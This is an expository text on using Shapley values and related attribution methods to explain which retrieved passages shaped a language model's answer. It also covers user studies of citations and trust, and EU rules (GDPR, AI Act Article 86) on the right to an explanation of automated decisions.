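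When we add the scores, $v(A)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels only if its value is the same both times. Suppose the payoff for the prompt with only passage A is 0.9 when the program calculates A's score and 0.7 when it runs the prompt again for B's. Half the difference, 0.1, is left over, so the scores no longer add up to the gain from having the passages. Storing the first payoff for each set of passages and reusing it, which is called caching, makes $v(A)$ cancel again.

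Efficiency holds for expected payoffs. If $\bar v(S)$ is the average payoff of set $S$ over all the answers the model might write, the expected scores are the Shapley values of $\bar v$, which add up to $\bar v(N) - \bar v(\emptyset)$. Naudot and colleagues write that sampling each set repeatedly does not restore efficiency. This is true for any finite number of independent draws, but the gap between the sum of the scores and this total shrinks toward zero as the number of draws grows.

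Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is. Suppose that, given the same passages, the model answers "the drug is safe" in 60 percent of runs and "the drug is not safe" in the rest. The program stores whichever answer came first. The scores then add up perfectly, but another run might have produced the opposite answer and very different scores.

The "yes" entries for symmetry and null player are also weaker than they look, because they apply only if the measured payoffs match exactly. With random answers, two copies of a passage will rarely produce identical measurements, so they will usually get somewhat different scores. A worthless passage will also get a small score by chance.

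The sliding-window method calculates Shapley values for a few neighboring inputs at a time and keeps everything else in the prompt. This takes many fewer runs, but it handles duplicates badly. If two copies of a passage are too far apart to fit in one window, one copy stays in the prompt whenever the method removes the other, so both score zero, as they do under leave-one-out.

Naudot and colleagues also tested the methods on GPT-4.1 mini, which had to name a disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. They compared each method's scores with Shapley values computed from fresh draws. As the number of symptoms changed, agreement with these values varied least for cached scores and most for leave-one-out. The experiment used only one model at low randomness, so it mainly illustrates the theory.

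The best fix is to keep the original answer and calculate its probability under each set of passages, as RAG-E does. This avoids the random variation that comes from generating new answers. If a provider returns only text, without probabilities, one can generate several answers for each set, use their average payoff wherever that set appears in the calculation, and report the spread along with the scores.

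### Turning an answer into a number

Naudot and colleagues score a new answer by how similar it is to the original. A small neural network converts each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the payoff is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$v(S) = \frac{E(R_N) \cdot E(R_S)}{\lVert E(R_N) \rVert \, \lVert E(R_S) \rVert},$$

where $R_N$ is the answer to the full prompt, $R_S$ is the answer to the reduced one and $E$ is the embedding. This improves on counting shared words, as TokenSHAP does, because two answers with the same meaning can score high even if they have few words in common. The trouble is that texts on the same subject also tend to have similar embeddings. "It is malignant" and "it is not malignant" share their subject and nearly all their words, so an embedding may place them close together.

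Suppose a pathology note in the prompt reads "the cells are not malignant", and the user has asked for a detailed answer. If the program removes "not", the model reverses its conclusion, but the similarity to the original answer might fall only from 1 to 0.95. If it removes "detailed", the model gives the same diagnosis in fewer words, and the similarity might fall to 0.80. "Not" would then score 0.05 and "detailed" 0.20, even though "not" decides the diagnosis. Naudot and colleagues did not test pairs like this, and the size of the problem will depend on the embedding.

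Using the probability of the original answer avoids this, since a model that now concludes "malignant" will give "not malignant" a low probability. A still sharper payoff compares the two answers directly:

$$v(S) = \log P(\text{not malignant} \mid S) - \log P(\text{malignant} \mid S).$$

Chen and Guo describe the same idea for models that sort text into classes. By linearity, the Shapley value for the difference between two classes is the difference between their Shapley values. The user has to name the alternative answer, but that alternative is often what she wants to know about.

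Even with a fixed answer, the sign of a SHAP score can depend on the scale used for the model's output. Kumar and Chandran (2021) found this in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* for logit and probit models, two standard statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes. They got different signs and different most important features from the same model depending on whether they explained the probability, the log-odds or the final decision.

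The same thing can happen with two passages. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.40 with neither passage, 0.60 with only passage A, 0.99 with only passage B, and 0.95 with both. Under the yes-or-no payoff, the answer counts as given if its probability is above one half.

| Payoff | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.08 | +0.47 |
| Logit | −0.42 | +3.77 |
| Yes or no | +0.50 | +0.50 |

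Passage A raises the answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.60 when it is alone and lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 when B is present. The rise is larger on the probability scale, but the fall is larger on the logit scale, because the odds drop from 99:1 to 19:1. A's score is therefore positive on the probability scale and negative on the logit scale. Neither scale is wrong, so anyone who publishes such scores should state which one they used. If the sign differs between scales, that is a good reason to look at the payoffs themselves.

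### Prompts with pieces missing

Horovicz and Goldshmidt's TokenSHAP removes some tokens and joins the rest, so "Which drug is safe for patients with kidney disease?" might become "Which is for kidney". The model may respond by asking what the user means. The missing words then get credit for keeping the question readable, regardless of what they contributed to the original answer. Other methods replace each missing word with a marker, which keeps the remaining words in place but still produces text that people don't write.

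*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same difficulty for models of tabular data. If one feature is always the product of two others, changing only that feature creates an input that could never occur. The model was not trained on such inputs, but its outputs for them still affect the scores. The paper also describes how researchers exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

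Removing whole passages distorts the prompt less, because a prompt with four passages looks much like one with five. Removing every passage is more of a problem, especially if the prompt still tells the model to answer only from the passages.

A Shapley value also depends on the baseline it is measured against. If the Berlin passage is the only one in the prompt and the model is just as likely to answer "Berlin" without it, the passage scores zero when the baseline is a prompt without the passage. If the baseline is instead a version of the passage that names Bonn, and the probability of "Berlin" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 with that version, the same passage scores 0.8. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example from tabular data. When the baseline is an average person, a person's height and weight both score zero if they are average, even though the model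 uses them.

A neutral baseline like Chen and Guo's works well for rating the tone of financial news, but there is no known neutral version of a retrieved passage about a drug trial.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that such choices undercut the main reason for using Shapley values, which is the proof that only one rule meets the conditions. The proof starts from a given payoff function, but researchers have defined that function in many ways, with very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". This is a little strong, since the proof still determines how to divide a payoff once someone has chosen the function, but it doesn't help with that choice.

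Their strongest example concerns the expected-output payoff that Lundberg and Lee used to define SHAP. In it, a model outputs $y^2$ and ignores $x$. In nearly all the data, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2 with equal frequency, so the average output is about 2.5. In one very rare case, both are 5 and the output is 25. Knowing that either feature is 5 is enough to identify this case, so the two features share the difference from the average, about 22.5, equally. $x$ therefore gets about 11.25, although the model never uses it.

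Sundararajan and Najmi saw the effect in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features. The model used only three of them, but this version of SHAP also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten scores identical, because no two patients would then share a value for any feature, so any one value would identify the patient.

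A similar problem can arise with text. Removing passages can leave a broken prompt, so a researcher could have a second language model fill each gap with plausible text based on what remains. A passage that the answering model did not use could then get credit because it helped the second model reconstruct a passage that affected the answer.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice of how to fill in missing features a catch-22. Filling them in realistically can give credit to features the model doesn't use, and filling them in without regard to the other features produces unrealistic inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, which replaces every missing feature with its value in one chosen baseline. This method always gives unused features a score of zero and has its own uniqueness proof, but it still needs a baseline.

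No baseline suits every purpose, so the practical fix is to report which one was used. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores, arguing that every such method builds in assumptions of this kind. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For retrieved passages, one can often calculate scores against two baselines, one with the passage deleted and one with an edited version in its place.

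### Passages that work together

Two passages can have the same Shapley values whether an answer depends on both of them or either one is enough. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 with both passages A and B in the prompt, and 0.2 otherwise. Each passage then has a Shapley value of 0.35. The values are also 0.35 if either passage alone raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 and adding the other has no further effect. But removing only A lowers the probability to 0.2 in the first case and leaves it at 0.9 in the second.

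Kumar and colleagues point out that, in general, if the payoff is zero unless every player is present, all players get equal shares, whatever they contain. The shares therefore depend on how one divides the text. If someone splits passage B into two halves and the model needs both, each of the three players gets about 0.23. Passage A's score falls by a third, although the prompt contains the same words.

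A single extra number separates the two cases. The interaction between A and B is what they add together beyond the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{AB} = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset).$$

If both passages are necessary, the interaction is $0.9 - 0.2 - 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7$. If either passage alone is enough, it is $0.9 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0.2 = -0.7$. The interaction is positive when the passages complement each other and negative when they overlap.

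Interaction indices extend SHAP-style scoring from single inputs to groups, but there are often too many groups to score. 100 sentences contain 4,950 pairs and more than 79 million groups of up to five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing indices could handle only about 20 inputs. It shows what single scores miss with a film review that contains "her acting never fails to impress". Scoring each word separately gives positive credit to both "never" and "fails", although neither word is positive alone.

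SPEX rewrites the payoff as a sum of terms, one for each group $T$ of inputs. This is a Fourier transform:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T).$$

Each term's sign depends on whether the prompt contains an odd or even number of the inputs in $T$. The coefficients $F(T)$ for the two passages are as follows.

| | Neither passage (constant) | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0.375 | −0.175 | −0.175 | +0.175 |
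| Either is enough | 0.725 | −0.175 | −0.175 | −0.175 |

A negative coefficient for A means that adding A makes the answer more likely on average. The coefficients for the single passages are the same in both cases, as the Shapley values were, but the last coefficient has a different sign in each case.

With 100 inputs, there are $2^{100}$ coefficients, far too many to compute. Usually only a few are large, and Kang and colleagues use this fact in their method, SPEX. It chooses which inputs to remove using an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. Each large coefficient leaves a recognizable pattern in the payoffs, which SPEX decodes to find the group of inputs responsible. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the effects of random removals up to 20 percent better than methods that score each input separately.

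SPEX still needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this about tenfold by noticing that interactions tend to be nested. If three inputs matter as a group, the pairs within that group usually matter too. ProxySPEX has three steps:

1. Remove random sets of inputs and record the payoffs.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to these results. This method adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it, and it is good at finding nested patterns.
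3. Read the Fourier coefficients off the fitted trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the two tasks where the researchers checked.

ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs about 15 to 25 percent better than LASSO, the sparse linear fit that ContextCite uses, on four datasets, including HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences of context. With the same number of runs, SPEX usually did no better than LASSO. Butler and colleagues tested the nesting on only 20 film reviews and 20 image captions, so it is less certain that the passages behind a generated answer interact this way.

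The comparison used LASSO because SHAP had done much worse in earlier tests. SHAP's $R^2$ was below zero, on a scale where perfect prediction scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. Three duplicate passages are enough to produce a negative $R^2$. If any one of them raises the answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.9 and the others add nothing more, Shapley's formula still splits the gain of 0.7 evenly among the three. It therefore predicts a probability of about 0.43 when only one is present, but the true figure is 0.9. Over all eight possible sets of passages, its $R^2$ is about −0.9. Shapley values were designed to divide a total, not to predict the effect of random removals, but readers use them for such predictions when they add up scores to guess what would happen without some passages.

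Interaction methods also have limits as explanations. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX's interactions on HotpotQA matched the sentences people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked pieces of text but not how they combine, so a match doesn't confirm the interactions. Even a correct interaction between "100 mg" and "20 percent" wouldn't show the doctor which calculation the model had done.

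### How many runs the scores take

Exact Shapley values take 32 model runs for five passages, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty. At one second per run, twenty passages would take about twelve days. These figures assume that the program stores the payoff for each set of passages. If it reruns the model each time it needs a payoff, ten passages take 10,240 runs.

Sampling reduces the computation but adds error. A common method draws random orders of the passages and averages what each passage adds. In the example where both passages are needed, A adds 0.7 in half the orders and nothing in the rest. With 25 random orders, the standard error of its score is 0.07, a fifth of the score. Halving that error takes four times as many orders. A difference of a few hundredths between two passages may therefore be due only to which orders were drawn.

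Testing a small random sample of token combinations, in addition to the prompts with a single token missing, can add noise to TokenSHAP's estimates without making them much more accurate. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found this by comparing the estimates with values computed from every combination. The estimates clearly improved only when TokenSHAP tested at least 40 percent of the combinations, or about 400 prompts for ten pieces of text. RAG-E's results with 100 sets suggest that better estimators need fewer prompts.

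Keeping the original answer fixed also reduces the compute each run needs, because the model reads the answer instead of writing a new one. But this reduction is hard to get with models that write long reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning stays in the prompt, it probably already contains the conclusion, so removing a passage barely changes the probability of the answer and every passage scores near zero. If the model writes new reasoning for each set of passages, ten passages give 1,024 sets, and at 10,000 tokens of reasoning per set, a single explanation takes over 10 million tokens. The new reasoning also brings back the randomness that fixing the answer was meant to remove.

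A compromise is to score the original reasoning and answer together as one fixed text. The scores then mostly reflect the reasoning, which has most of the tokens, and a passage can get credit for a remark that had no effect on the conclusion. Naudot and colleagues suggest making the reasoning steps the players instead of the passages. This would show which steps mattered to the answer but not where the steps came from.

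### What one can infer from a score

People usually want attribution scores so they can predict things such as whether the answer would change if a passage were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a broad class of models, scores like SHAP's can be no better than guessing for this purpose. It cites a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference isn't safe in general.

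It has four conditions:

- The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. If the output is a sum of separate effects, each feature also gets the score it would have alone. SHAP has both properties.
- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its current one. The researchers note that a similar proof would work for discrete features with more than a few values.
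- The baseline includes some values outside that range.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the ways in question near the current input and follow simple piecewise-linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose someone uses a score to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises or that it falls as the feature increases. Let specificity be the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of accepting the second when that is true, each for the least favorable model. Then, however the person uses the score,

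$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

A SHAP score depends on a comparison with baseline values far from the current input, so changing a model's behavior far from that input can give the score any value, even if the behavior nearby stays the same. In a simple example from Kumar and colleagues, a model outputs $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, and a person with $x = 1$ gets 2, so the feature has a Shapley value of 2. The person might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the output further, but 2 is the maximum, and any change in $x$ lowers the output.

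Because a theorem about the worst-case model could matter little in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether scores could show which way to change a feature or whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. The theorem doesn't cover those methods, so Sarpong and Commey overstate its scope when they describe it as a limit on every feature-attribution method.

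Two other papers prove that Shapley values can also rank features badly. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts a feature as relevant if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. It proves that, for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can score zero.

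Something similar can happen with passages if their effects cancel. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.2 with no passages, 0.6 with A, 0.9 with B and 0.5 with both, perhaps because A and B partly disagree. A adds 0.4 when it comes first and subtracts 0.4 when it comes second, so its average effect, and therefore its score, is zero even though it changes the answer's probability both times. These proofs show that bad cases exist, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question of how often language models produce them to future research.

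Kumar and colleagues add that a Shapley value may not match the question people have in mind. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They find some comparisons more meaningful than others, but Shapley's formula averages over all of them. In their example, a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. People tend to name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation is necessary. For a beetle with both mutations, Shapley's formula gives the temperature two thirds of the credit and each mutation one sixth. The formula still ranks the temperature first, as people do, so the conflict here seems milder than Kumar and colleagues suggest.

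Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply if a retrieved passage can only be present or absent, because the passage then has just two values. But its content can change in countless ways, and no score based on removal can show how the answer would respond to such a change, for example if the drug dose were 40 mg instead of 100 mg. Even for removal, a score of 0.35 doesn't show whether the answer would stay the same without the passage.

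Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. This can take many runs, such as the roughly 20,000 needed in their example to detect whether any of ten pixels affects an image model. With five passages and a fixed answer, however, computing exact Shapley values already involves measuring all 32 payoffs, and one can use these to answer several questions that the scores can't.

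| Question | Shapley values alone | All 32 payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the passages together raise the answer's probability? | Yes | Yes |
| Would the answer still be likely without passage A? | No | Yes |
| Would passage A be enough alone? | No | Yes |
| Do A and B overlap or complement each other? | No | Yes |
| Would the answer change if A contained a different figure? | No | No |

A developer could publish the payoffs beside the scores without any extra computation. Ten passages produce 1,024 payoffs, which is too many to read, but a program can search them for the smallest set of passages whose removal makes the answer unlikely. The staff whose assistant keeps quoting an old price could use that set as a list of the pages to correct.

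## What citations and scores do for readers, and what the law requires

Most readers see a citation number at the end of a sentence rather than a table of payoffs, and they have to decide whether to trust the sentence or check the source first.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust. In March 2024, they recruited 303 people through the survey site Prolific and asked each to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers' website cut them to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. Of those who saw citations, 110 got links to relevant pages and 87 got links taken at random from other people's questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

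The website found the relevant pages by searching Google for ChatGPT's finished answer and taking the top results. Even these pages therefore had no influence on the answer, so on the causal account they did not explain it. Participants saw only the bracketed numbers unless they moved the mouse over one to display a web address.

| Citations shown | Ratings | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
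| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

Citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, or roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. Five citations did not raise it significantly more than one did. Random assignment should have made the answers about equally accurate in every group, so the extra trust didn't reflect better answers.

Ding and colleagues' figures only weakly support their claim that trust rose even when the citations were random. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, they found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. Trust was therefore only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, and the standard error of that difference is probably about 0.1.

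The gap between random and relevant citations is also hard to explain. Participants could discover that a citation was random only by checking it, and they checked citations on just 193 of 1,976 answers. Checking would have had to lower trust by almost three points to produce a gap of 0.27 across all answers. But participants who checked random citations still rated those answers 7.55 on average.

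The two groups may have differed by chance. Each person gave about ten ratings, and the analysis treats them all as independent. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the true standard errors would be almost twice as large. The effect of relevant citations would still be statistically significant, but the difference between random and relevant citations would not.

### Does checking a citation lower trust?

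Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. In the researchers' regression, each additional point of trust was associated with a drop of 0.058 in their measure of checking. Because participants chose whether to check, this correlation doesn't show that checking lowered trust. The paper's summary sounds as if it did, since it describes a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations".

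The theory behind the study suggests that doubt leads people to check sources, not the reverse. It comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who treats trust as "anti-monitoring", meaning that people who trust a mechanic don't stand over him while he works. Likewise, a participant who already doubted an answer would be more likely to check its source. To find out whether checking itself lowers trust, researchers would have to choose at random who checks.

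Ding and colleagues also compared participants' ratings for the three questions before they checked a citation and the three questions after. They found no significant change, even when the citation turned out to be random. Discovering one irrelevant source apparently didn't make people trust the chatbot much less on later questions, although there were few such cases.

The study probably overestimates how many people read the sources. Moving the mouse over a citation number counted as a check, even if it was an accident or the participant only glanced at the address. Among participants who saw one citation per answer, 24 of 96 checked at least once, compared with 59 of 101 who saw five. Five numbers may have made people more curious, but they also take up more of the screen, which makes accidental checks more likely. But participants earned two dollars for asking whatever they liked, so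 they had little reason to care about the answers and much less reason to check them than a doctor choosing a dose would have.

### Do sources help people catch errors?

Higher trust is useful only if the answer is reliable. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that citations can create a false sense of trust, because a passage can support an answer and still be wrong or misleading. It cites an experiment by Si and colleagues (2023) in which 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims. Workers who read ChatGPT's explanations were about as accurate as those who read passages from a search, and they worked faster, but they relied too much on the explanations when those were wrong. Giving people both didn't clearly help.

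*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Participants relied more on the model's answers when they included an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when sources were provided. This supports the practical case for citations, that they let readers verify what a model writes. But the questions had clear right answers, and sources may help less when a conclusion depends on many studies.

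Attribution scores are harder for readers to understand than citations. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and another tool for explaining models, and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. These were professionals working with tables of data, where the meaning of a feature such as age is clear.

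More information can also make people worse at spotting mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) found that people who could see how a simple model worked were less able to notice its large errors. The paper suggests that the extra detail overwhelmed them.

Scores for passages might be easier to use than scores for features, because a reader can read the highest-scoring passage. But she could easily misread a score of 0.45 as meaning that the passage is 45 percent reliable or supplied 45 percent of the answer. To show that such scores help, researchers would have to plant errors in generated answers and give some readers citations, others highlighted passages and others scores. They would then have to count the errors readers caught and the correct answers they wrongly rejected. Asking people how much they trust the answers would not be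 enough, because a display that raised trust in every answer, right or wrong, would look like a success.

### A refused phone contract

Some people have a legal right to an explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman identified as CK. A phone company refused her a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, had found that she was not creditworthy.

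Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information suggested that her credit was very good. It therefore couldn't explain why the phone company had refused her.

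The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Its main reason was that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand what led to it. The judgment also sets out what the explanation has to be like:

- It must let the person understand which of her personal data went into the decision.
- It must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
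- The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.
- For credit scoring like this, a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula and the value it had given CK on each factor. He also wanted a list of scores from the months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information. The Court didn't require all of this. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

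The words "actually applied" seem to set a stricter standard than the support account does. A company that gave good reasons for a refusal would not meet this standard if those reasons played no part in the decision. But the Court didn't require a complete record of the computation, which the most demanding account might require, since few people could use one to contest a decision.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. By analogy, a decision may still count as solely automated if an official signs every draft from a language model without reading the file, though the SCHUFA case was not about generated text.

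### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right that applies even when a human makes the final decision. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organization that used an AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right has several conditions:

- The organization based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits and systems that assess creditworthiness, other than those for detecting fraud.
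- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already gives her this right. If the GDPR covers the decision, Article 86 may therefore add little.

Working out when the right in Article 86 begins is difficult. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change Article 86 but delayed many of the rules around it.

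| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties that follow |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The right in Article 86 seems to apply only from December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk doesn't apply until then. A court could still decide that people have had the right since August 2026, because Article 86 itself isn't among the delayed provisions.

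The Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, except that public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. A bank that kept an old credit system unchanged might never have to give an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR could still require one. Replacing the language model in a RAG system would probably count as a significant change, but adding documents to its collection probably would not.

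The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work from its high-risk category, but not systems that profile people. A company might also claim this exemption for a tool that only drafts letters, but judging someone's finances from her personal file looks a lot like profiling. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026 and must publish final ones by August 2027.

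### A benefits refusal with two citations

Suppose a city pays housing benefit only to people with less than 10,000 euros in savings, and uses a RAG system to draft its decisions. For one applicant, the system retrieves the savings rule (passage A), a bank statement showing 12,000 euros (passage B) and a letter from her explaining that 4,000 euros of this belongs to her sister (passage C). The model drafts a refusal that cites A and B. None of the court rulings described here covers a case like this, so what follows is analysis.

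The two citations would let her check whether the rule is current and whether the bank statement is accurate, and she could contest the decision if either was wrong. But she would need other information too.

| What the applicant may need to know | Does the list of A and B supply it? |
|---|---|
| The rule and the evidence that support the refusal | Yes |
| Which facts on the bank statement counted | Only if the letter names them |
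| Whether the model took her sister's money into account | No |
| Whether anything else in her file affected the result | No |
| What would have led to a different decision | No |
| What the system did and what the official did | No |

The list is also unreliable evidence of what the model "actually applied". If her address had caused the refusal and the model had then cited A and B because they supported it, she would see the same two citations.

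Attribution scores would supply some of the missing information. Suppose A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.45 for the refusal, and C has −0.10. C's negative score suggests that the letter counted slightly in her favor. She couldn't learn from it whether the city would have approved the benefit if it had believed her, or what proof would have been enough. If the city sent her only these three numbers, she couldn't easily understand or contest them, which is much the same problem as with the formula that the Court of Justice of the European Union found inadequate.

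A better method follows from the Court's suggestion about different personal data. The city could change the savings on the bank statement to 8,000 euros, run the system again and see whether it approves the benefit. It could also add the bank's confirmation that 4,000 euros belongs to the sister. If the model then approves the application in repeated runs, the city can tell her that this proof would have changed the result. Changing only her address would test for a reason that the citations might not show, and an approval would be a sign of possible discrimination.

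These tests explain the model's draft, but not necessarily the decision. If an official reads the whole file and refuses the benefit because of the savings rule, that rule is the reason for the decision, whatever happened inside the model. Citations to A and B could then describe the main elements of the decision well, even if the model had added them afterwards. But Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role, which the citations don't provide. If the search had missed the applicant's letter and the official had read only the retrieved passages, the official would not have known about the sister's money. The city would need to tell the applicant that the system had selected the pages the official saw.

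A bank that used a similar system for loans could face the same questions. Being unable to inspect the weights of another company's language model would be a poor excuse under the GDPR for not answering them, since complexity doesn't remove the duty to explain. The bank could also run the same tests as the city, which don't require the weights.
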